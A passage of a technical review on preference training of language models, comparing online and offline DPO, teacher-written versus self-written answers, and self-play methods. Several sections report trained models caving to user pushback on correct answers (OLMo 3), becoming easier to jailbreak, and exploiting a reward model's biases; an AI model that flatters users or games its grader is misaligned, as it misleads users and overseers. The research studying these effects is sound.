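Offline training worked better when the data was closer to the starting policy. Datasets that paired an answer from the starting policy with one from an online policy after 800 steps worked better than datasets that paired answers from steps 800 and 4,000. A larger difference in quality between the two answers had no consistent effect. Even so, none of the new datasets clearly beat the original one. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting policy on every answer in the original data, both chosen and rejected, so that data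 was already close to what the policy wrote.

### Why sampling helps when it adds no information

The online policy's advantage is puzzling because all of the proxy's information about the golden model's preferences came from pairs that the offline policy also had. Sampling more answers and scoring them with the proxy adds no information about those preferences, since under the data processing inequality, passing data through an intermediate model can lose information about the source but never add any.

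Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and both are trained perfectly. Any policy defines a reward through the probabilities it gives to answers, and any reward has a best policy. Similarly, when estimating the size of a square from noisy measurements, fitting its side length or its area gives the same most likely square.

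*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of small open models. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. Offline and online training both used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. The win rates below, from a later version of the paper, show how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person, averaged over three runs.

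| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, online DPO was about six points ahead at both sizes. In the original version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller and smaller fractions of the data and found a gap of 10 to 12 points throughout.

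Their explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than writing. In their example of a maze, a judge only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from relatively few examples, so a reward model may learn a good rule from data that is too sparse for a policy to learn every turn. Online training then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. Offline DPO has to choose among all the policies that fit the pairs, including many that would not score well under any simple rule.

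In support of this, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the size of the policy. They also reasoned that the online advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and devised two such tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

In the first task, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a round of online DPO on top of it raised this only to 23.2%. The second task scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference summary hidden from the model. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Here offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO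 0.358.

Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. For ROUGE-L, a reward model is unlikely to learn to predict how well a summary matches a text it can't see, so an online policy trained with that reward model shouldn't be expected to improve.

Swamy and colleagues also tested rival explanations for online training's advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%, so the number of sampled answers was probably not the cause. They then replaced the human comparisons with pairs written by the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO won 56.8%, and online DPO from the same starting policy, using a reward model trained on those labels, won 58.8%. This narrowed the gap from six points to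 two. But another round of online DPO, with new answers from the policy that offline DPO had produced, reached 65.2%. This matches Tang and colleagues' finding about closeness to the starting policy. A fixed dataset that the policy wrote itself can provide most of the benefit of the first online round, but it is less useful for the next one.

### Learning to judge without learning to write

Swamy and colleagues observed that a separate reward model ranks answers more accurately than a policy trained on the same pairs. They argued that the policy does worse because it has to learn something as complex as writing. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge this step in the argument in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, where they prove that a policy can learn to judge answers perfectly without learning to write them.

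As in DPO, the policy's reward for an answer is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the ranking depends only on how much each answer's probability has changed from the reference model. To rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the policy's total probability of being correct needs to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, this factor is about 22,000. A model that had one chance in a trillion of writing a correct answer could therefore learn to rank all answers this way and still have only about one chance in 45 million of writing a correct one.

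They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be very hard in general. A policy based on Pythia-1B learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the policy never wrote a correct route, even for networks in its training data.

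Razin and colleagues instead blame the policy's sensitivity to particular words. Training the policy to favour one answer may not raise the reward it gives a paraphrase of that answer, and can even lower it. A separate reward model scores an answer using the language model's internal summary of the whole text, which is often similar for both wordings. In experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, separate reward models were more accurate than the policies when the test answers had been paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the policies ranked answers about as well as the reward models or better.

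Razin and colleagues didn't test the online advantage, so their results don't contradict it. If they are right, a reward model may still be a better guide to fresh answers, which often express familiar ideas in new words. Their Hamiltonian policy is also an extreme example of Tang and colleagues' finding that a policy's accuracy as a judge is a poor guide to how well it writes. But online training could not have helped that policy, because it never wrote a correct route for a judge to approve.

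### When fresh answers matter little

How much sampling helps also depends on where the best answers lie. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this by varying how stale the policy's own answers were. Each update used 64 answers, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at a time. With batches of 64, every update used answers from the current policy, while with batches of 256, the fourth update used answers generated three updates earlier.

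Tajwar and colleagues trained policies on simple length rewards, so they could see exactly what the policy was supposed to learn. When the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting policy rarely gave, policies learned faster from fresher answers. Freshness helped even more when the researchers cut short 95% of the answers in the preference data, which made the data unlike the starting policy's answers too. When the reward favoured answers of average length, which the policy already wrote often, freshness made almost no difference, and runs using the freshest answers were sometimes unstable.

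The pattern for rare answers also held on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, where a reward model trained to imitate human preferences scored the answers. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was most effective when all the answers were fresh. People tend to prefer longer answers than the starting policy gives, so this task also requires a substantial change in behaviour.

Some algorithms could reuse answers without much harm. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in early RLHF, did about as well with eight updates on each answer as with one. This is because PPO limits the influence of answers that the current policy has become much more or less likely to give. A simpler method, which imitates the best of several sampled answers, improved when it used each answer twice but got worse with heavy reuse.

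Tajwar and colleagues also examined the downward push on rejected answers, which they call a negative gradient. In offline training, DPO did better than imitating only the chosen answers, both on AlpacaFarm and with the larger Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. The benefit again disappeared when the starting policy already wrote answers of the right length. In the length experiments that required a large change, combining fresh sampling with the negative gradient, by applying DPO to fresh answers ranked by a reward model, worked best. Sampling finds new answers near the policy's current behaviour, and the negative gradient quickly moves probability between them.

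Pushing down the probability of rejected answers did not always lower that of the chosen ones. With Pythia on AlpacaFarm, both became less likely, but with Mistral on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more likely while the rejected ones became less likely. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this is because the two answers in an UltraFeedback pair often come from models of different ability, which makes them easier to tell apart. Pythia and Mistral also differ in size, which may have contributed.

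### Correcting stored mistakes and new ones

A mismatch between stored and current answers can hurt performance even without a preference loss. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on examples in which a wrong first attempt at a problem is followed by a correct second one. During training, the model got better at correcting first attempts written by the original model but worse at correcting its own.

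The model had learned to correct the mistakes in its training data, but by then it was making different ones. Squeezing can't have caused the decline, because this training only imitates examples and doesn't push rejected answers down. Some of the decline could also come from better first attempts, which may leave the model with the mistakes that are hardest to fix. Still, a test on only the stored attempts would have shown steady progress, and the problem would have gone unnoticed.

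### A recent multilingual test

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared preference data from the policy itself with preference data from another model. The policy was EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. It wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages, and a separate reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. For the rejected answer, they took the one closest to two standard deviations below the average score, since earlier work had found that the very worst answer is a less useful contrast. They then trained EuroLLM on these pairs with ordinary offline DPO.

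Zhang, Basirat and Elliott repeated the procedure with answers from aya-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and kept everything else the same. They measured the results on EuroEval, which tests reading comprehension, knowledge, common sense and grammar. The table shows the change in EuroLLM's score after training on all seven languages together.

| Language | EuroLLM's own answers | aya-3B's answers | Advantage of own answers |
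|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The model's own answers worked better in five languages, but the average advantage was only about 0.2 points. The Italian result also depends heavily on the training set. When EuroLLM trained on Italian alone, its own answers raised the Italian score by 3.6 points and aya's answers lowered it by 0.5, the opposite of the result in the table. Italian has only three datasets in EuroEval, so a change in the score on one of them can shift the average a lot.

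Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that the source of the answers matters rather than their quality. Their experiment can't separate source from quality, because aya is a third of EuroLLM's size and probably writes worse answers. Training aya on EuroLLM's answers would be a useful test, since the off-policy answers would then come from the larger model.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also tried online DPO on Danish, with 16 new answers to each prompt and the same reward model. Offline DPO on EuroLLM's own answers gained about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more. They suggest that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, but caution that a small test in one language is only suggestive. Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues also used separate judges and still found an advantage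 for online training, so exploitation can't be a general objection to training online with a separate judge.

The choice of benchmark may be part of the reason. In the Llama-3-8B experiment described earlier, three online rounds scored higher than three passes over a fixed set when tested on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares open-ended answers. EuroEval consists mostly of questions with definite answers, so a policy could learn to write replies that a judge prefers without scoring much higher on EuroEval.

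## What happens when a much stronger model writes the preferred answers

In the multilingual test, the outside writer was smaller than the policy, but developers usually take answers from the best model they can get. For example, Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset pairs chosen answers from GPT-4 with rejected answers from LLaMA-13B, an early open model. Nobody has to judge these pairs, because the labels depend only on which model wrote each answer, and GPT-4's answer is usually better.

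Training on preference pairs can make a policy behave worse even when a much stronger model wrote the preferred answers. The policy may pick up the stronger model's style without the substance, or it may learn to state things that the stronger model's training covered but its own did not.

### Telling the writers apart

Suppose the teacher uses bullet points in 80% of its answers about Paris and the policy uses them in 30%. A classifier that looks only for bullet points, and guesses when both answers or neither have them, picks out the chosen answer 75% of the time. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove the general rule for pairs in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one:

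$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|p_f(\text{chosen writer})-p_f(\text{rejected writer})\big|$$

Here $p_f$ is the share of a writer's answers that have some feature $f$, and $\mathrm{Acc}_f$ is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only $f$. Collecting more pairs doesn't remove the difference in $p_f$ between the teacher and the policy, because it comes from how the two models write. Averaging over all subjects can hide this difference. If the teacher uses more lists than the policy for mathematics and fewer for history, the two differences may cancel in the average, but a model that recognises the subject can still use both to predict which answer is preferred. Stylistic differences tend to cancel out when many models write both the preferred and rejected answers and a judge chooses by content, except where better answers really do have more of the feature.

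DPO is vulnerable to such shortcuts because a pair loses weight in the gradient once the policy has separated its two answers. If the policy can separate them by style alone, the pair loses its weight before the policy has learned anything from the content. By the time the loss on a pair reaches 0.01, its weight is also about 0.01, down from 0.5 at the start.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found signs of this in safety training. They took six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and fine-tuned each on a mixture of general and safety examples. They then built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 prompts in SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and trained each model on each set with DPO. They gave every trained model 100 harmful requests, had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5, and counted an attack as successful if the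 answer got a 5. The last column shows the attack success rate averaged over all six models.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Six models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o's over the policy's | 56% | 52% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger open model's over the policy's | 50% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| SafeRLHF's chosen answer over the policy's | 64% | 56% | 68% | 57% |
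| SafeRLHF's original human-labelled pairs | 27% | 25% | 41% | 26% |
| Best over worst from six similar models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28% |
| Best over worst from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22% |
| Best over worst of the policy's own | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14% |

The first three recipes label each answer by its source, and attacks on the resulting models succeeded more than half the time. In the other four, people or a reward model compared the answers, and attacks succeeded between 14% and 28% of the time. The strength of the outside model seems to matter much less. SafeRLHF's answers came from models derived from Alpaca, many of them no larger than the policy, and using those answers as the chosen ones harmed safety as much as using GPT-4o's. The pool of eleven models included GPT-4o and four large open models, yet training on its answers produced far safer policies than training with every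 GPT-4o answer labeled as chosen.

Labelling by source may also do harm by training the policies against their own refusals. The policies had already had some safety training, so some of their answers were presumably refusals, and the first three recipes label all of those refusals as rejected. Wang and colleagues didn't count them. Lowering the probability of these refusals could explain part of the result without any stylistic shortcut.

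The results are less clear on whether the policy's own answers are better than a mixed pool. Among the last three recipes, which all use a reward model to pick the answers, the policy's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate. But Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure based on stock refusal phrases. By that measure, attacks succeeded 54% of the time after training on the policy's own answers and 36% after training on the pool of eleven. The recipes that label by source did worst on both measures.

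Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may not need expensive human data or more capable models for safety training. But the best recipe still depended on outside supervision, because its reward model had to learn preferences from another source.

The damage hardly showed in average scores on general tests. Wang and colleagues trained separate policies on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested their knowledge and common sense. For each starting model, the average scores differed by no more than about two points between recipes, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training with GPT-4o's answers, compared with 47% after training on the original data. A higher TruthfulQA score, 50% instead of 39%, offset this loss in the average.

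Training looked very successful when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, because the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With the policy's own answers, the loss stayed fairly high and fell slowly. Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the policy's with almost no overlap, but had much more trouble when the policy had written both.

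Across models and recipes, attacks succeeded least often when the preference pairs were moderately separable. Wang and colleagues suggest that very separable pairs can lead models to learn shortcuts, while pairs that are hard to separate may contain too little information about safety, or contradictory labels. However, the recipes with the most separable pairs were also the ones without a judge, so the pattern doesn't show that high separability made attacks more successful.

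They also tried to find the shortcut. Training on the original pairs gave an attack rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, 60% when they removed formatting marks, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each rate has a standard error of about five points, so none of these changes clearly helped. Either the policy was exploiting a subtler shortcut, or the harm had a different cause.

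### Details that the policy cannot see

A teacher's answer can also contain information that the policy can't get. This happens easily with images, because a stronger model may recognise small objects that a weaker one can't make out. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a living room in which the teacher notices a computer mouse near a laptop and a floor lamp in the background. A student that can't see these objects still gets a lower loss for mentioning them. It can learn that descriptions of living rooms often mention such things, so it starts to guess. In the paper's example, the student invents a mirror, a poster and a blue wall.

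In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with good vision, described randomly chosen images, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B was then fine-tuned on the descriptions. The benchmark was POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in a picture. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false sightings, was 85.87%, compared with 88.91% for Qwen. LLaVA scored lower after fine-tuning on 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 descriptions, and more data made its score worse.

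LLaVA's descriptions also got worse. On AMBER, a benchmark for invented details, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image rose from 7.6% to 9.2% after training on 10,000 of Qwen's descriptions. The share of descriptions with at least one invention doubled, from 31.2% to 62.7%. Training on the same number of LLaVA's own descriptions left both rates nearly unchanged, at 7.5% and 30.6%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the decline.

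Longer descriptions may explain much of the doubling. If errors are independent, a description that names five objects, with a 7.6% error rate per object, has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error. With ten objects and a 9.2% error rate, the chance is about 62%. A model that had learned to name twice as many objects, with only slightly lower accuracy on each, would produce roughly these figures.

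The experiment also provides only limited evidence about preference training with proprietary teachers, because Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected answers, and an open-weight teacher about the same size as the student.

Yang and colleagues got much better results from a proprietary teacher with the same student. In their OPA-DPO method, described earlier, GPT-4V uses the image and a reference answer to correct the wrong sentences in LLaVA's descriptions, changing as little as possible. The chosen answer therefore keeps most of the policy's own wording and level of detail.

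Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on these revisions and the reference answers lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with an invention from 34.7% to 23.2%, and the descriptions covered slightly more of what was in the images. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's text therefore doesn't always make a student invent more. Whether it does probably depends on what the teacher adds. Accuracy on POPE still fell, from 84.9% to 82.5%, because the model answered "yes" less often. A lower POPE score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model reports more things that aren't there, which suggests some caution about the POPE result in Chen and colleagues.

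Yang and colleagues also tested the stages of their method separately. When they applied DPO to the corrected answers without fine-tuning first, 22.6% of the model's descriptions contained something invented, compared with 11.6% when they fine-tuned first. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the rates were 27.5% and 12.8%. The final 7-billion-parameter model also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images, 47.9% compared with 51.6% originally, so it made fewer mistakes partly by leaving out uncertain details.

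### Having the policy check its own sentences

Chen and colleagues propose avoiding the mismatch by using only what the policy itself can recognize in an image. For example, LLaVA may write that there is a clock on the wall, then correctly answer "no" when asked whether the image contains a clock. When the model writes freely, it tends to mention objects that usually appear in such a scene, while a direct question makes it check for one object. This is a form of the generation–verification gap defined earlier.

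In one experiment, LLaVA described 500 images and was then asked whether each object it had invented was in the image. Deleting the objects it said were absent reduced invented objects from 14.3% to 9.3% of all objects mentioned, which implies that LLaVA caught about two fifths of its inventions and confirmed the rest. The experiment did not measure false alarms, because LLaVA was never asked about objects it had described correctly.

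Their training method, OSCAR, builds each description one sentence at a time. The model proposes several next sentences, and a tree search explores where each might lead. This helps because a harmless opening can lead to an invention two sentences later. Two scores guide the search:

- For each sentence, the policy gives its own probability that the sentence mentions nothing absent from the image.
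- For each branch, the policy completes the description, and a program compares the objects in it with the dataset's list of what is in the image. A single invented object gives a score of zero. Otherwise the description gets a score for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition.

The best and worst descriptions in the tree become a preference pair, and so do good and bad alternatives for the same sentence. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA on 120,000 such pairs with DPO, then repeated the process twice, each time with the updated model. On Object HalBench, another test of image descriptions, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 32.0% after the first round, 28.6% after the second and 27.6% after the third. On AMBER, that share fell from 31.2% to 17.2%, but the share of objects that the descriptions covered also fell, from 49.6% to 45.7%.

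Despite its name, "self-calibration" relies on the dataset's list of objects. In a single round, the search with only the policy's own checks lowered the Object HalBench rate from 49.0% to 45.6%. Using only the second score, which includes the comparison with the list, lowered it to 44.0%, and using both lowered it to 32.0%. The policy's checks were useful, but produced only a small improvement on their own. OPA-DPO's final rate on AMBER, 11.6%, was also lower than OSCAR's 17.2%, although the two teams measured slightly different starting rates for the same model.

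### How good the chosen answer has to be

Preferred answers may not need to be excellent, which can be harmful, and mediocre ones may be good enough. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can learn from the difference between two answers even when neither is better than the policy's own.

The first experiment varied the number of bold section headings in the training answers. Llama-3.2-3B originally wrote an average of 5.9 sections per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a three-section answer was preferred to a two-section one, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, DPO lowered the average to 1.1. The policy had learned that more sections were better, and it wrote far more of them than any training example contained.

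Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data behind Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had GPT-4o choose among answers from many strong models. They started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and used the same prompts, but without a judge, taking every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as Qwen 2.5 3B's 57.5. It scored 63.4 after training on the small models' pairs, compared with 63.0 after training on the Tülu 3 data, whose GPT-4o labels alone had cost about $10,000. However, the starting model had already been fine-tuned on data that included answers from GPT-4o, a strong model.

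Geng and colleagues then trained with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the quality of each model's answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average gap within a pair grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the policy's own, but made little difference beyond that. Only two pairings left the policy worse than before. In both, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen wrote the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of answers much better than the policy's own makes it unlearn good behaviour.

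Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, start from the same model and reach almost the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen answers sets an upper limit on what DPO can achieve. They ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model. When they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the chosen answer step by step, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. In another comparison with identical chosen answers, nearly doubling the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers raised the score only from 31.6% to 33.0%.

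Their own theory doesn't support such a ceiling. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, drawn independently. Pan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The formula depends on the two writers only through the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the starting policy answers 60% of some questions correctly, the chosen writer 50% and the rejected writer 40%, and the writers differ in no other way. The odds of a correct answer are 1.5 times as high for the chosen writer as for the rejected one. With $\beta=1$, the policy's odds rise by a factor of 1.5, and it answers 69% correctly. With $\beta=0.1$, they rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and it answers 99% correctly. Training normally stops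 well short of this optimum, but it moves the policy in the direction that Geng and colleagues describe, and the policy ends up better than either writer.

Geng and colleagues observed such gains. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, training on pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models raised the policy's score from 76.0% to 79.8%. Those two models scored 66.2% and 39.2%.

Pan and colleagues are right, though, that the chosen answers provide almost all the training signal in one common setup, where a teacher's answers stay fixed as the chosen ones while the current policy keeps writing new rejected ones. Because the policy's probabilities sum to one, pushing down answers sampled in proportion to those probabilities has no net effect on average. At small $\beta$, training is then approximately supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, plus a KL penalty. In their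 UltraFeedback experiment, this kind of online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8%. The mismatch that Chen and colleagues found with fine-tuning could therefore carry over to this kind of preference training. If the rejected answers come from an old version of the policy or from another model, the downward pushes no longer cancel, and the rejected answers also affect what the policy learns.

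The remaining disagreement comes partly from what the teams measured. Pan and colleagues emphasise AlpacaEval, where going from the lowest to the highest quality of chosen answer gained 10.7 points, compared with 3.4 on MMLU and 1.1 on GSM8K. AlpacaEval scores also varied most between the small-model datasets in Geng and colleagues' experiments, from 15.8% to 36.1%. Both teams found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers stops helping at some point. Some of the weaker chosen answers in the UltraFeedback experiment may also have been worse than the policy's own, and Geng and colleagues agree that quality matters in that case.

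### Learning every difference at once

The ratio formula also applies to unwanted differences. If the chosen writer uses bullet points, flatters users or gives in to pressure more often than the rejected writer, DPO amplifies that difference.

Geng and colleagues give a reason to expect the useful differences to have the larger effect. They model the policy and the two writers as linear classifiers. Training moves the policy's parameters along the difference between the writers' parameters. Part of that difference is useful, because the chosen writer is more accurate, and part comes from the writers' mistakes. The policy improves as long as the useful part outweighs any overlap between the writers' mistakes and its own. With thousands of parameters, randomly chosen mistakes hardly overlap. For example, if the policy is 80% accurate and the writers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of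 random pairs of writers will improve the policy once there are more than 2,000 parameters.

But language models trained on similar text may share mistakes, and the guarantee holds only for a limited amount of training. If training continues indefinitely, the policy eventually points in the direction of the difference between the writers, including the mistakes.

Curci and colleagues found that preference pairs written by two fixed models often worked poorly. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and generated new answers to its prompts with several pairs of models, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. Training on the original data, which combined answers from many models with a judge, raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-model datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other policies also did worse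 on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than on the original data. For most of the policies they tested, using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss.

This conflicts with a result from Geng and colleagues, who trained the larger OLMo 2 7B on preference pairs from two small Qwen models. It scored 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 it scored when trained on its original data. The two experiments used different policies, answer-writing models and benchmarks, so it isn't clear why one team succeeded and the other didn't.

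Training on preference pairs from a stronger and a weaker model can make a policy less safe when the stronger model is the less safe of the two. Qwen 2.5 3B does better than the 1.5B version on most tests but is easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering harmful requests. In the Tülu experiment, the policy trained on pairs from these two models also became easier to jailbreak. Its average resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%, compared with 79.1% after training on the original Tülu 3 data.

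### The pairs behind OLMo 3

The developers of OLMo 3, a family of open models released in late 2025, kept the contrast between chosen and rejected answers but took the chosen ones from a strong model, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account by the project's team, this pairing closely resembles the one Hugging Face used for SmolLM 3. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), justifies the contrast with a result from the version that reasons step by step. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made that model worse, but using the same reasoning as chosen answers, paired with much worse ones, made it better.

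The developers combined several kinds of preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) count 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 longer conversations. According to slides from the RLHF Book, the developers deliberately added weak models to the judged pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The data therefore had both good chosen answers and a large contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

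It also had the side effect of making the model abandon correct answers more often when challenged. Blank and colleagues asked the model factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training on only the two-model pairs raised the rate to 35%, while training on only the judged pairs raised it less than half as much as the full dataset did. When they swapped the labels on the two-model pairs, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

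The policy can't have learned to abandon correct answers by copying examples. Only 4% of the conversations in the data have more than one turn, and a search found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact, none of which shows the assistant abandoning a correct answer. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. In 15 further runs with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained policy gave in. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which also suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers is the main cause.

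Removing the most suspicious examples did little, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. A developer could instead measure how often each writer gives in before generating any pairs, but this only works for behaviour someone thinks to measure. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, found that preference training had also made the model worse at handling harmful requests, which its researchers knew to test for. The same audit found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, which a developer probably wouldn't think to test for.

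## How a model that grades its own answers amplifies its mistakes

To keep a policy from picking up a teacher's habits, a developer can train it on its own answers. How much this "self-play" can amplify a mistake depends on the method used to pick the better answer.

### Who picks the winner

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) trains a policy without a judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a dataset of good answers. In each round, the policy answers the same prompts, then trains with a loss almost identical to DPO's. The dataset's answer is always chosen and the policy's is always rejected. The updated policy writes the next round's rejected answers. If the policy writes that the Louvre opens on Tuesdays, that answer is rejected even if nobody notices the mistake.

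The signal fades as the policy gets closer to the dataset. If $p_t$ is the policy in round $t$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers, the best next policy is

$$p_{t+1}\ \propto\ p_t\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly each round holds the policy to the previous version. Once the two distributions agree, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes, so the quality of the dataset is a ceiling. In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about one point together.

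The winning answers in SPIN's experiment come from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the policy was in effect learning to imitate a proprietary teacher, although SPIN's designers describe the winning answers as human-written. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method and also takes its winning answers from the dataset, but it keeps generating rejected answers during training because SPIN's become outdated as the policy changes within each round.

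*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO; Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses an external judge. It samples several answers from the latest policy and uses PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, to estimate how often each would be preferred. Training moves the policy towards answers with high win rates, aiming for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, SPPO raised the length-corrected win rates of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct by more than 11 points, to 28.5% and 38.8%. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the strength of each preference to how similar the two answers are in meaning, but it also takes its labels from an existing reward model.

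PairRM makes mistakes too, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Wu and colleagues report that models trained with iterative versions of DPO and IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they were optimised for PairRM's scores. However, PairRM stays frozen during training, so its scoring doesn't shift towards whatever the policy has started to write.

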